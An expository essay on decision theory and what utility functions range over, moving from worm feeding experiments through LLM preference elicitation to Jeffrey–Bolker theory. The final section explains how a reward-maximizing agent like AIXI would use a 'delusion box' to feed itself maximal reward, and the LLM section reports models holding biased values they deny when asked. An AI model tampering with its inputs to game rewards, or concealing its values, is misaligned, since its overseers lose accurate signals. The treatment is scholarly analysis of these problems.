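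Katzen and colleagues describe earlier work in which newly hatched larvae gathered equally on both foods, then came to prefer the good one over about a day of eating. They therefore tested "trained" worms, which had spent 18 to 24 hours on a plate with patches of both foods, and untrained worms, which had eaten only *E. coli*, the usual laboratory diet.

For the test, a suction clamp held each worm by its middle where two streams of liquid met, one carrying each food. The worm's head was free to swing between them. A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded every contraction, or "pump", for 12 minutes. The experimenters treated pumps as money. If a stream is twice as dense, each pump brings in twice as many bacteria, so the price of a food in pumps per bacterium is 1/d, where d is its density. Nobody had to impose a budget, because a pump in one stream is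 a pump not spent in the other. Since some worms pumped far more than others, the experimenters divided each worm's consumption by its total number of pumps, which makes every budget equal to 1:

q_G/d_G + q_F/d_F = 1,

where q_G and q_F are the amounts of good and fair food eaten.

The consistency condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If an agent chooses bundle a when bundle b was also within its budget, its choice reveals that a is at least as good as b. If b would have left part of the budget unspent, and more food is always better, a must be strictly better. An agent violates GARP if its choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that a is at least as good as b, and another choice reveals that b is strictly better than a.

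A hypothetical worm can violate the axiom in two choices:

| | Density of good food | Density of fair food | Share of pumps on good food | Good food eaten | Fair food eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice a | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Choice b | 1 | 2 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

At the first densities, eating bundle b would have used 0.75/2 + 0.5/1 = 0.875 of the worm's pumps. The worm could have eaten b and had an eighth of its pumps left for more food, but it chose a, so a must be better than b. At the second densities, it chose b when a would have used 0.5/1 + 0.75/2 = 0.875 of its pumps, so b must be better than a. No utility function that increases with both foods is consistent with both choices.

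The study used 203 worms, 104 trained and 99 untrained, at seven combinations of densities. The average choices of each group contained no violations. The experimenters also generated 100 million artificial data sets by varying the averages within their margins of error, and found no violations in those either.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass the seven-combination test 87% of the time. They then fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict their choices in a more demanding test with eleven combinations, which random choices pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed, and still passed at least 98% of the time when random variation was added, but no worms actually took this test. Each worm faced only one combination of densities, so no individual could have violated GARP, and the utility function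 that fits the results describes an average worm.

A simple habit is also enough to satisfy GARP. Katzen and colleagues prove that an animal can't violate GARP in this set-up if the share of pumps it spends on the good food never falls as that food becomes relatively denser. In the table, the bundle common to both budgets is 2/3 of a unit of each food. To violate GARP, the worm would have to eat less than 2/3 of a unit of the good food when that food is dense, and more than 2/3 when it is dilute. But a worm with this habit eats more of the good food when it is dense, because it spends at least as large a share of its pumps on it and gets twice as much from each pump. Real worms have roughly this habit. They pump at nearly the same rate in both streams and choose by keeping their heads longer in one of them. So a system this simple can be consistent without anything like a calculation of utility.

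The experimenters went on to fit a utility function that economists often use for shoppers,

U = (βq_G^ρ + (1 − β)q_F^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here β is the weight on the good food, and ρ measures how readily one food replaces the other, with ρ = 1 for perfect substitutes. Training raised both. The function fits the choices well, but its values are only ordinal, because GARP concerns choices between guaranteed bundles rather than lotteries. The square of U predicts the same choice from every set but can favour different gambles, just as two sets of utilities with the same ranking led to different decisions about the walker's umbrella. The worms' choices therefore can't distinguish U from its square. That would take choices between gambles, like those the macaques made for fruit juice.

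The outcomes in this utility function are amounts of two species of bacteria, which the experimenters chose. They had some evidence that the worms distinguish the two species as different kinds of food. Worms pumped equally fast in either food if they had grown up on it, and more slowly in the unfamiliar one. This would be hard to explain if one food were just a stronger version of the other.

The worms' goal is less clear. If they had wanted only the good food, or as much food as possible, they would have put nearly all their pumps into one stream, but they usually ate some of both. Maximizing growth does not explain the mixed diet either. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the good food and 0.43 on the fair food, a ratio of about 1.16, so a worm that maximized growth in this simple sense would take the denser food unless the densities were within 16% of each other. Katzen and colleagues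 suggest that the worms may benefit from variety or from checking the other stream. They also mention that a worm may be unable to stop its head from swinging in time, in which case part of the apparent preference for a mixed diet would come from limited control of its movements.

The experimenters first looked for the utility function in a pair of smell-sensitive neurons called AWC. These became more active when food disappeared, and more so for the good food than for the fair food. Switching from good food to fair food also excited them, and training strengthened this response. But across the seven combinations of densities, their activity didn't correlate with utility, the worms' preferences or any of the other economic quantities the experimenters tried. It was highest near equal densities, where the foods differed mainly in quality. Katzen and colleagues conclude that AWC signals changes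 in relative food quality. Worms with a mutation that impairs AWC and another pair of neurons still preferred the good food, but training had no detectable effect on them. Mutants with little dopamine didn't benefit from training either. Since the worm has twelve pairs of neurons that respond to food, others may represent utility, or the worm may choose without representing it.

### Language models and written outcomes

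Experimenters can offer a language model far more outcomes than they can offer a worm, because the outcomes can be sentences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 of them, including "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented these in pairs to 23 models, 18 of them open-weight, and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

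They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The choices of larger models fitted such a function better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model settled each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. For the largest models the figure was below 1%.

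Unlike the worm study, this one included lotteries, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". Von Neumann and Morgenstern define the utility scale by an agent's choices between lotteries, so expected utility fits those choices by construction. Mazeika and colleagues derived their scale from how consistently a model chose between outcomes, so the utility of a lottery could differ from the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. The same was true for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, where the difference had a correlation of about −0.68 with scores on a general-knowledge test. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" came close to an average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. "I eat mushrooms" required the same kind of average over details.

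Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. The experimenters asked about N lives in various countries, and fitted curves of the form

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

to the answers for each country X. By finding numbers of lives with equal utility, they inferred that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly. Mazeika and colleagues take the pattern of choices to reveal values that the denial conceals. But the denial is also something the model does, and a utility function that fits only answers of "A" or "B" leaves it out. The format itself excludes the answer that two groups of people matter equally. Small but regular tendencies in how a model breaks ties could then look like a rate of exchange.

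Averaging over both orders has a similar drawback, because a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time and the method records it as indifferent. This matters less for the larger models, whose choices were more decisive across variations of a question.

The model's choices also have no consequences. Katzen's worms swallowed what they chose, but the model doesn't receive the kayak it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore describe their data as mostly stated preferences. To look for a link to other behaviour, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A simple classifier could also predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, with more success in larger models. These results are stronger evidence than pairwise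 choices alone, though the answers to the open questions are still only stated preferences.

The fitted values are easy to change. The experimenters trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The rate at which it chose its own highest-utility option when answering open-ended questions fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%.

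All these utility functions are defined over a list of descriptions. "You receive a kayak" covers a kayak by a lake and a kayak in a desert, and a model must fill in the rest. Two sentences can also describe the same situation, as "200 of 600 people survive" and "400 of 600 people die" do. A utility function over sentences may give them different values without contradiction, just as a function over histories can accommodate someone who pays to trade an apple for itself. To treat the function as one over states of the world, an experimenter has to add the requirement that equivalent descriptions get equal utilities and check whether the model meets it.

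### A causal test for agency

So far the modeler has decided in advance to treat the bacterium, the worm or the language model as an agent. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to test whether a system is one. Roughly, they define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

To apply the definition, we list some variables and work out which affect which. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its causes determine it. We then change the mechanism of some outcome and check whether the mechanism behind the system's behaviour changes in response. If it does, the system counts as an agent. To find what the agent values, we cut the links from that outcome to its further effects. If the behaviour still adapts when the outcome's mechanism changes, the agent values the outcome for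 its own sake, not only for what it leads to.

A model of *E. coli* can start with just two variables, the direction the cell ends up travelling and the occupancy of its receptors afterwards. If an experimenter moves the attractant from the left to the right, the cell travels right instead of left. Its behaviour has adapted, so it counts as an agent. If the cell can't metabolize the attractant, occupancy no longer leads to growth, but the cell still adapts. By this test, occupancy is what the cell values.

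If we add the recent change in receptor occupancy as a variable and describe the cell's behaviour by how often it tumbles, the same cell is no longer an agent. Wherever the attractant is, the cell tumbles less when occupancy has just risen, so moving the attractant changes the input to this rule but not the rule.

The verdict changes again if the variables cover many generations. Suppose the attractant becomes a sign of poison. Cells that swim towards it will leave fewer descendants, and in time the rule for tumbling is likely to change. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* reports a similar change involving a benefit, in which bacteria that acquired the ability to metabolize pollutants apparently also evolved to swim towards them. Over this timescale, the adaptation depends on growth and reproduction. If occupancy affected neither, selection would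 not preserve the cell's attraction to anything.

A rock on a hillside passes the two-variable version of the test as easily as *E. coli* does. If the variables are the direction in which the rock rolls and its final height, moving the valley from left to right makes the rock roll right, so it appears to value low ground. It no longer appears to do so if the variables include the slope under it, since it always rolls down whatever slope it is on. The two cases differ only once the variables cover many generations, because making low ground harmful to rocks would not change how later rocks roll.

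## Preferences over propositions instead of worlds

The causal test's result for *E. coli* depended on which variables the modeler listed. A modeler might hope to avoid that choice by taking the complete list from physics, so that a world is a full physical configuration and utility is a function of it. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) calls these two assumptions, together with a third that the utility function is computable, "reductive utility". He had heard people defend the whole view only in conversation, but he thinks many people take much of it for granted.

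He argues against each part. On his account, beliefs are about whatever the agent can think about. An agent infers quarks from what it senses, just as it infers tables and chairs, so it has no reason to build all its beliefs out of physical configurations. If utility is a function of physical configurations and the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a way to detect beauty in quarks. The agent doesn't need this if it evaluates "the garden is beautiful" directly.

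Demski gives a simple counterexample to the view that utility functions must be computable. An agent gets utility 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. The utility function is computable if some program can read any such string, print its utility to any requested precision, and stop. Given the world in which all the digits are 0, the program would have to stop after some number of digits, say a thousand, and print a number near −10. But it would then print the same number for a world in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001, where the utility is 10. So no program computes this function.

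The agent can still act on these preferences, because it needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to pressing on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it ever will press falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. Since pressing is worth 10, the agent should press at once. Demski doesn't claim to have solved the harder puzzle in which waiting one more day is always better.

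He later conceded in the comments that he had tied computability to the other two assumptions to make several points at once. Someone could hold that utility is an uncomputable function of physical worlds. That would answer the button example, but the agent would then have a utility function over objects it can't think about.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey, who published a decision theory in 1965 in which people both believe and desire propositions. Ethan Bolker, who objected to ranking impossible acts, supplied the axioms soon afterwards. Acts are propositions too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I take the train" differs from "it rains" only in that the agent can choose to make it true.

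Jeffrey's theory has no separate class of outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains why using one of Savage's own examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer thinks she is to get cramp, the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely she then is to drown, and so on. The value of every proposition is an average over details of this kind, as it was for "I eat mushrooms".

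Formally, the propositions make up a Boolean algebra. If it contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". It contains a proposition T that must be true, such as "A or not A", and a proposition F that can't be. The agent ranks everything in the algebra except F. Bolker adds two conditions:

- The algebra is complete. Given any collection of mutually incompatible propositions, even an infinite one, it contains the proposition that one of them is true.
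- The algebra is atomless. For every proposition except F, it contains a more specific one that isn't F either. "I swim" divides into "I swim and get cramp" and "I swim and don't", each of these divides again, and the division never ends.

A proposition that described only one possible world could not be made more specific, so an atomless algebra contains no such proposition. Broome still thinks of propositions as sets of possible worlds, but none of these sets has only one member. An agent with such an algebra never has to evaluate a particular microstate, because none of its propositions picks one out.

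The agent's preferences must be complete and transitive, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. They must also be continuous, which means roughly that if a sequence of propositions narrows or widens towards a limit, their positions in the ranking approach the limit's position. The other two axioms are specific to this theory.

Averaging applies to two propositions, A and B, that can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them, and if it is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" ranks equal to both. Someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank "I visit one or the other" between the two.

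The impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally likely. Take two incompatible propositions A and B that the agent likes equally, and a third, C, that is incompatible with both and that the agent likes more or less than them. If A and B are equally likely, C has the same weight in "A or C" as in "B or C", so the agent should be indifferent between the two. If A is more likely than B, C has less weight in "A or C", so the agent should not be indifferent. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every such C.

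Bolker proved that if preferences satisfy these axioms, there are a probability P and a desirability D such that the agent prefers the proposition with the higher desirability. For any incompatible X and Y,

D(X or Y) = [P(X)D(X) + P(Y)D(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose X has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 10, and Y a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 0. Then

D(X or Y) = (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4.

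The answer is below 5, the midpoint, because Y is more likely than X. Now split X into two halves, each with a probability of 0.1, worth 14 and 6. The calculation becomes

(0.1 × 14 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4,

as before. The result never depends on how one divides a proposition. The reason is that probability multiplied by desirability simply adds up: the halves contribute 1.4 and 0.6, and X as a whole contributes 2.

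### What becomes of coarse outcomes

Dietrich's axioms, which don't require this partition invariance, allowed an agent to value an outcome at 10 and the two finer outcomes it covers at 5 and −40. Averaging rules that out if both finer propositions are in the algebra, since 10 doesn't lie between 5 and −40. It doesn't constrain an agent that had never thought of the finer propositions when it settled on 10.

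The stability condition on coarse outcomes also no longer matters, because Jeffrey's theory doesn't require a single number for "I eat mushrooms" that fits every act. "I forage and eat mushrooms" and "I buy and eat mushrooms" are separate propositions with their own desirabilities, and the desirability of "I eat mushrooms" is an average over such cases, weighted by the agent's current probabilities for them.

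For the same reason, the possibilities an agent considers can depend on what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. She would naturally divide the future by how long she will live, but smoking affects that. Savage's axioms are plausible only if the states are independent of the acts, so under his theory she would have to use states such as "my body is the kind that smoking harms". In Jeffrey's theory she can use lifespans, each weighted by its probability given that she smokes or given that she quits.

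Probabilities conditional on an act bring a well-known problem. If a gene caused both smoking and lung disease, and smoking itself did no harm, "I smoke" would still be bad news and have a low desirability, though quitting wouldn't help. Broome grants that such objections may be cogent against a theory of decision but holds that they don't affect a theory of valuation. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post from 2025, similarly distinguishes a framework, which describes beliefs and desires, from a rule for choosing. Causal decision theorists can keep Jeffrey's propositions and change only the probabilities they use to compare acts. The question of what utility attaches to belongs to the framework, so this section can set the dispute aside.

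### How much the preferences determine

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, only the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary. Bolker's theorem leaves more open. If P and D represent an agent's preferences, so do

D′ = (aD + b) / (cD + d) and P′ = P × (cD + d),

provided that ad − bc is positive, that cD + d is positive for every proposition, and that P′ assigns 1 to T. Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. When c is 0 it is the familiar positive linear change, and the probabilities stay the same. When c isn't 0, they change too.

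For example, suppose Z, the proposition that neither X nor Y is true, has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −4, so that T has a desirability of 0. We then multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + D/10, where D is its original desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor.

| Proposition | P | D | P′ | D′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 |
| X or Y | 0.5 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
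| Y | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| X or Z | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Y or Z | 0.8 | −2.5 | 0.6 | −3.3 |
| Z | 0.5 | −4 | 0.3 | −6.7 |

Both pairs of functions obey the desirability rule and rank the propositions in the same order. The same is true of all the finer propositions, as long as none is as bad as −10. Yet Y is more likely than X on the first description and less likely on the second. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that such disagreements are inevitable, because two different probability functions on an atomless algebra must rank some propositions differently by likelihood. The preferences do determine the relative probabilities of equally desirable propositions, which the impartiality test measures.

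The ratios between differences in desirability also depend on the description. The gap between X and Y is two and a half times the gap between Y and Z on the first description, but only three quarters of it on the second. Preferences over propositions therefore don't fix these ratios, whereas choices among Savage's acts fix them within each state, as Baccelli noted.

Extra conditions can restore it. The change above was possible only because nothing was as bad as −10. If there are propositions of every desirability, however high or low, cD + d can't be positive for all of them unless c is 0. An agent would then have to be able to imagine things getting better and worse without limit. Alternatively, the theory can take as given the agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely, alongside its preferences. This is reasonable, but it means beliefs are no longer derived from preferences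 alone.

### Doing without lotteries and impossible acts

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* sets two requirements for a theory that treats the agent as part of the world it thinks about. "Richness" requires the theory to include every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself, such as "I will pick up the pen". "Austerity" requires it to leave out whatever the agent thinks impossible.

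Savage's theory fails both conditions. His states describe only what lies outside the agent's control, so the agent has no probabilities for its own acts. The agent must also rank impossible acts, including most of the traveller's 64 acts. In Jeffrey's theory, all such contradictions are the same proposition, F, which the agent doesn't rank.

A lottery violates austerity in a less obvious way, because it ties a prize to an event that may be unable to cause it. Broome's example is that fine weather tomorrow can't depend on a coin toss. By contrast, propositions joined by "or" keep the probabilities they already have, so nobody has to imagine the world working differently.

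The animal's calibration can therefore do without a lottery. Suppose the animal expects a full meal with probability 0.35, a mouthful with probability 0.15 and nothing with probability 0.5, and that a meal is worth 1 and nothing 0. "A full meal or nothing" is worth 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. That is too low to match the mouthful, which the animal values at 0.7. But one can trim the second part. If the wind is from the north on three tenths of the days with no food, "a full meal, or nothing and a north wind" is worth

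0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7,

provided the wind doesn't affect how bad it is to go hungry. Because the algebra is atomless and complete, there is always a piece of the right size. The endless division of propositions thus replaces Savage's endless coin tosses and Gaifman and Liu's spinner.

Both requirements have drawbacks. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that stretching the words "state" and "act" can make Savage's theory richer, and asked whether Jeffrey's theory demands more of the agent, which must supply a whole structure of propositions before it can express a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a different worry about richness, that an agent that assigns a probability to "I take the train" seems to be watching itself from outside when it ought to be deciding.

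Austerity also prevents an agent from evaluating options it is certain it won't take. If the traveller is certain that she will take the train, "I go to the airport" has a probability of zero and drops out of the ranking. A commenter on the post welcomes this, and describes someone who repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one with $100 in it, and finds out after each choice what both contained. When she thinks "I should have entered the other room", the useful part of her thought is a lesson about the next pair of rooms. That works for repeated choices, but it leaves out regret over a choice she will never face again.

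### Whether worlds return

Probabilities and utilities for microstates can be converted into desirabilities by taking the desirability of a proposition to be the average utility, weighted by probability, of the microstates in which it is true. The coarse-grainings described earlier are therefore a special case of Jeffrey's theory, except that Jeffrey requires the algebra to be atomless. The conversion also works in the other direction, though less naturally. One can define a world as a consistent set of yes-or-no answers to every question in the algebra, and Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s that any Boolean algebra is equivalent to an algebra of sets of such worlds. There is then a utility function over the worlds whose averages give the desirabilities.

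This function is like the density of a metal rod at a single point. We can weigh any piece of the rod, however short, but a point has no weight, and changing the density there doesn't change the weight of any piece. Similarly, each world in an atomless algebra has probability zero, so changing its utility doesn't affect any of the agent's preferences. Demski remarks in the comments that the function may also be uncomputable even if the agent can compute every desirability it uses, as in the button example.

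These worlds also aren't microstates, unless the agent thinks in terms of physics. An animal's worlds would settle every question it can ask about food and warmth, but might not specify anything about particles. If an agent has both kinds of concept, its algebra can contain "there is a meal here" and "the molecules are arranged in this way" without defining the first in terms of the second or connecting them by a coarse-graining. The agent can be uncertain whether a given arrangement counts as a meal, and it weighs the two cases by their probabilities. But it must treat "there is a meal or there isn't" as certain, so if there is no fact of the matter for some arrangements, the algebra misdescribes them.

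### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of agents, agrees with Demski that utility shouldn't depend on microscopic physics. But in a review of his post, she called Jeffrey's theory only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify what language the agent uses to construct its propositions or how the agent updates their desirabilities after an observation. She also wanted proofs that an agent built this way does something useful.

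Updating is the easier part, at least when the agent learns a proposition already in its algebra. After it learns E, the new desirability of X is the old desirability of "X and E". For example, "I eat mushrooms" had a desirability of −0.1 when one fifth of the mushrooms were foraged, and this falls to −40.5 if the eater learns that hers came from the forest. Kosoy's point about language is harder to answer, because an eater whose algebra has no proposition about poison can't learn about it, and Bolker's axioms don't explain where a new proposition comes from or what desirability it should have. Binmore's difficulty with small worlds therefore remains when we replace outcomes with propositions.

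Kosoy also thinks the move is unnecessary, because a utility function can be defined over a macroscopic description of the world while the agent learns the microscopic details separately. In an exchange under the post, Demski saw this as another way to avoid defining utility over microscopic details, but he doubted that people have a single macroscopic description. The same person may think about an issue sometimes in the terms of classical economics and sometimes in those of a hippie, and the two vocabularies largely describe different things. Reconciling the values expressed in each takes philosophical work, and Demski saw no reason to assume that this work ever ends in a function over a fixed set of entities.

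Kosoy replied that if she cares about people, her utility function contains some model of what a person is, even if the model is complicated and has fuzzy edges. On the economist and the hippie, she thinks that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that no mathematical principle of rationality need explain how they change. She and Demski disagree partly about what a theory of preference is for. Kosoy wants to know what an ideal agent could prefer, which a fixed description may be enough to capture, while Demski wants a theory that covers people, and a ranking of propositions in mixed vocabularies seems to describe them more accurately.

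In her other objection, which concerns the button, she doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and finds discontinuous ones poorly motivated, since they may have no best policy. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10. Pressing on any given day is worse than pressing a day later, yet an agent that always waits gets the worst result. Demski answered that he wants to allow as many kinds of rational preference as possible, to avoid excluding any that people have. If there is no best policy, he would settle for a limit on the loss. An agent that presses on day 100 loses at most 0.01 compared with pressing on any other day.

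Kosoy then questions whether propositions make such preferences any easier to handle. Suppose someone picks a computer program by tossing coins, and the button gets pressed on the day the program halts, if it ever does. Anyone can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, and no program can compute it. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate towards the true value, but we can never compute how large the remaining error is. If the constant is Ω, the desirability of the agent's present prospects is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω), which is also uncomputable.

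The objection refutes any claim that propositions make the problem disappear. In the earlier example the arithmetic was easy because the probabilities were halves, quarters and eighths. Kosoy's case is hard because the agent's belief about the button is uncomputable, whether or not the agent cares if anyone presses it.

Demski told another commenter that the standard approach has trouble because it requires countable additivity. This rule makes the probability of "on day 1, or day 2, or day 3, and so on" the sum of infinitely many probabilities, and no agent can enforce that by adjusting finitely many beliefs. He said that Jeffrey's theory doesn't need the rule. However, Bolker's version does, because a complete algebra contains that endless proposition and the continuity axiom ties its place in the ranking to those of its finite parts. Getting the freedom Demski wants requires weakening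 the axioms, and Bolker's theorem then no longer applies.

### Endless propositions and finite agents

Atomlessness is a strange requirement for the preferences of an animal or a person. Splitting a proposition in two, then splitting each part, and so on for sixty rounds yields more than 10¹⁸ propositions, and a complete ranking has to include all of them and the results of every further division. Demski defends the condition as a description of how people imagine things, since one can always add a fact that a scenario didn't mention, however detailed it is. But being able to add a detail to any scenario is a much weaker condition than already having a preference about every more detailed scenario.

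Without atomlessness, the preferences reveal much less. An animal that distinguishes only a full meal, a mouthful and nothing has seven propositions to rank: these three, the three pairs joined by "or", and T. Suppose it is indifferent between a mouthful and "a full meal or nothing". With a meal worth 1 and nothing worth 0, the mouthful is worth

P(meal) / [P(meal) + P(nothing)].

That is 0.7 if the two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.15, and 0.4 if they are 0.2 and 0.3. The ranking of seven propositions is consistent with both pairs.

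The difficulty belongs to Bolker's theorem more than to the theory of desirability. Another commenter on the 2025 post suggested taking the desirability rule as an axiom, together with the ordinary axioms of probability, and omitting the theorem. The rule works perfectly well for seven propositions. If one also sets the desirability of T at 0, as Jeffrey often did, every desirability measures how good or bad a piece of news would be, and the value of a negation follows:

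D(not X) = −P(X)D(X) / [1 − P(X)].

If X has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 10, "not X" has a desirability of −2.5, which agrees with the table. On this account, an animal could have definite probabilities and desirabilities for its few propositions, but a modeler would need evidence of its beliefs that is independent of its preferences. Anyone who agrees with Baccelli that a representation theorem should base probabilities on behaviour will find this requirement unacceptable.

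A different response keeps the rich algebra and lets the agent leave parts of it unranked. A reply under the 2025 post recommends Richard Bradley's work on incomplete attitudes, in which everything the agent evaluates is still a proposition. Such an agent is usually described by a set of pairs of P and D, and it prefers one proposition to another only if every pair ranks the first higher. If the animal's set contains one pair on which "a full meal or nothing" is worth 0.7 and one on which it is worth 0.4, and a mouthful is worth 0.5 on both, the animal has no preference between them. It isn't indifferent either, since it would still have no preference if the mouthful were slightly larger and worth 0.51. This describes a finite agent's preferences more accurately, but it doesn't predict what the agent will choose when the pairs rank the options differently.

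A person may revise a probability because she has thought for longer, but in Jeffrey's theory as described so far, beliefs change only when the agent learns something. Allowing incomplete preferences doesn't fix this. Demski's preferred version therefore replaces Bolker's axioms with logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in sentences. A share pays 1 if its sentence turns out to be true, and its price serves as the sentence's probability. Prices may be inconsistent on any given day, but no efficient trading program can exploit them to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

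Demski adds shares in utility to this market. The shares might pay out gradually, as the agent receives rewards. He argues that even if they never paid out, they would have a price, as collectors' items do, and trading would make the prices of utility under different conditions increasingly coherent. At any moment the market has priced only finitely many sentences, so a finite agent can run it, and it doesn't use a utility function over worlds. Utility is instead an uncertain quantity that the agent keeps estimating.

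He offered this as a sketch, and its guarantees about the button are weak. If waiting brings some benefit each day, such an agent might never press the button while always expecting to press it eventually, and its expectations would be coherent from day to day. Logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle, and whether an agent will ever stop procrastinating may be one of them.

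## Preferences over what the agent senses or infers

The shares in Demski's market might pay out as the agent receives rewards. These rewards are percepts, meaning inputs from the agent's senses or sensors. An agent could care only about its percepts. Such an agent has a fixed list of possible inputs and always knows which one it has just received, so its utility function needs no coarse-graining of microstates, and a bet on its next input always settles.

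The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2005. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) explains how it works. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses about its environment are computer programs that take in actions and print observations. A program of n bits has an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. The agent discards every program whose output doesn't match what it has observed, and uses the rest to predict the rewards that would follow each action. The utility of a history of actions and observations is its latest reward, and the agent takes the action with the largest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon.

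No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. The utility function doesn't refer to particles, food or anything else that causes the inputs. If the most likely program at first simulates particles, and the agent later discards it for one that simulates fields, a reward of 0.8 is still worth 0.8.

### Agents that alter their inputs

Such an agent can also get its rewards by tampering with its sensors. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this in 2011 with a "delusion box", a function d that the agent chooses and that stands between it and its environment. When the environment sends observation o, the agent receives d(o), and d can turn every observation into one with a reward of 1. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it could then earn without using it. As Hibbard summarizes the argument, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it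 is worth at most rP + (1 − P), because the average reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if

P > rP + 1 − P, that is, if P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.8, P must exceed 0.83, and the agent can raise P that high by exploring until it is nearly sure the box is there. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about agents that seek particular observations and agents that try to predict their next observation, though Hibbard notes that their arguments aren't complete proofs.

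Using the box is not a mistake according to the agent's own utility function. It is a mistake only if the agent, or whoever built it, wanted something that the rewards normally indicate.

Hibbard found an alternative by considering his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges them reasonably happy. He bases this on a mental model that he has inferred from what he has seen and heard. If he watches a film, he doesn't revise his opinion of the real world, because he knows that the film is make-believe. He therefore calculates an agent's utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It then averages over the sequences of hidden states z that the program might have passed through:

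u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

In one of his examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. A random draw resets it every fourth step, and in between it keeps its value. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it has guessed the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, its average utility is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

If the agent feeds itself false observations, it can only guess at random and averages 0.5, so it leaves its sensors alone. In his other example, the utility depends on a variable the agent never observes and must infer from two others, and the agent again has a reason to keep observing.

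Hibbard concludes that such agents avoid deluding themselves because they need accurate estimates. He acknowledges that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has learned to predict it. His examples also make information unusually valuable, since the agent gets utility by guessing correctly. If utility is instead 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the agent can do nothing for him, accurate news of Smith has no effect on expected utility. Neither does the delusion box, because the agent's model includes the box and predicts that false observations won't change Smith's health. This reason to ignore the box applies whether or not the agent needs information. Hibbard also proves, under some usual assumptions, that the agent won't rewrite its utility function to reward delusion, since it would judge the new function by the old one.

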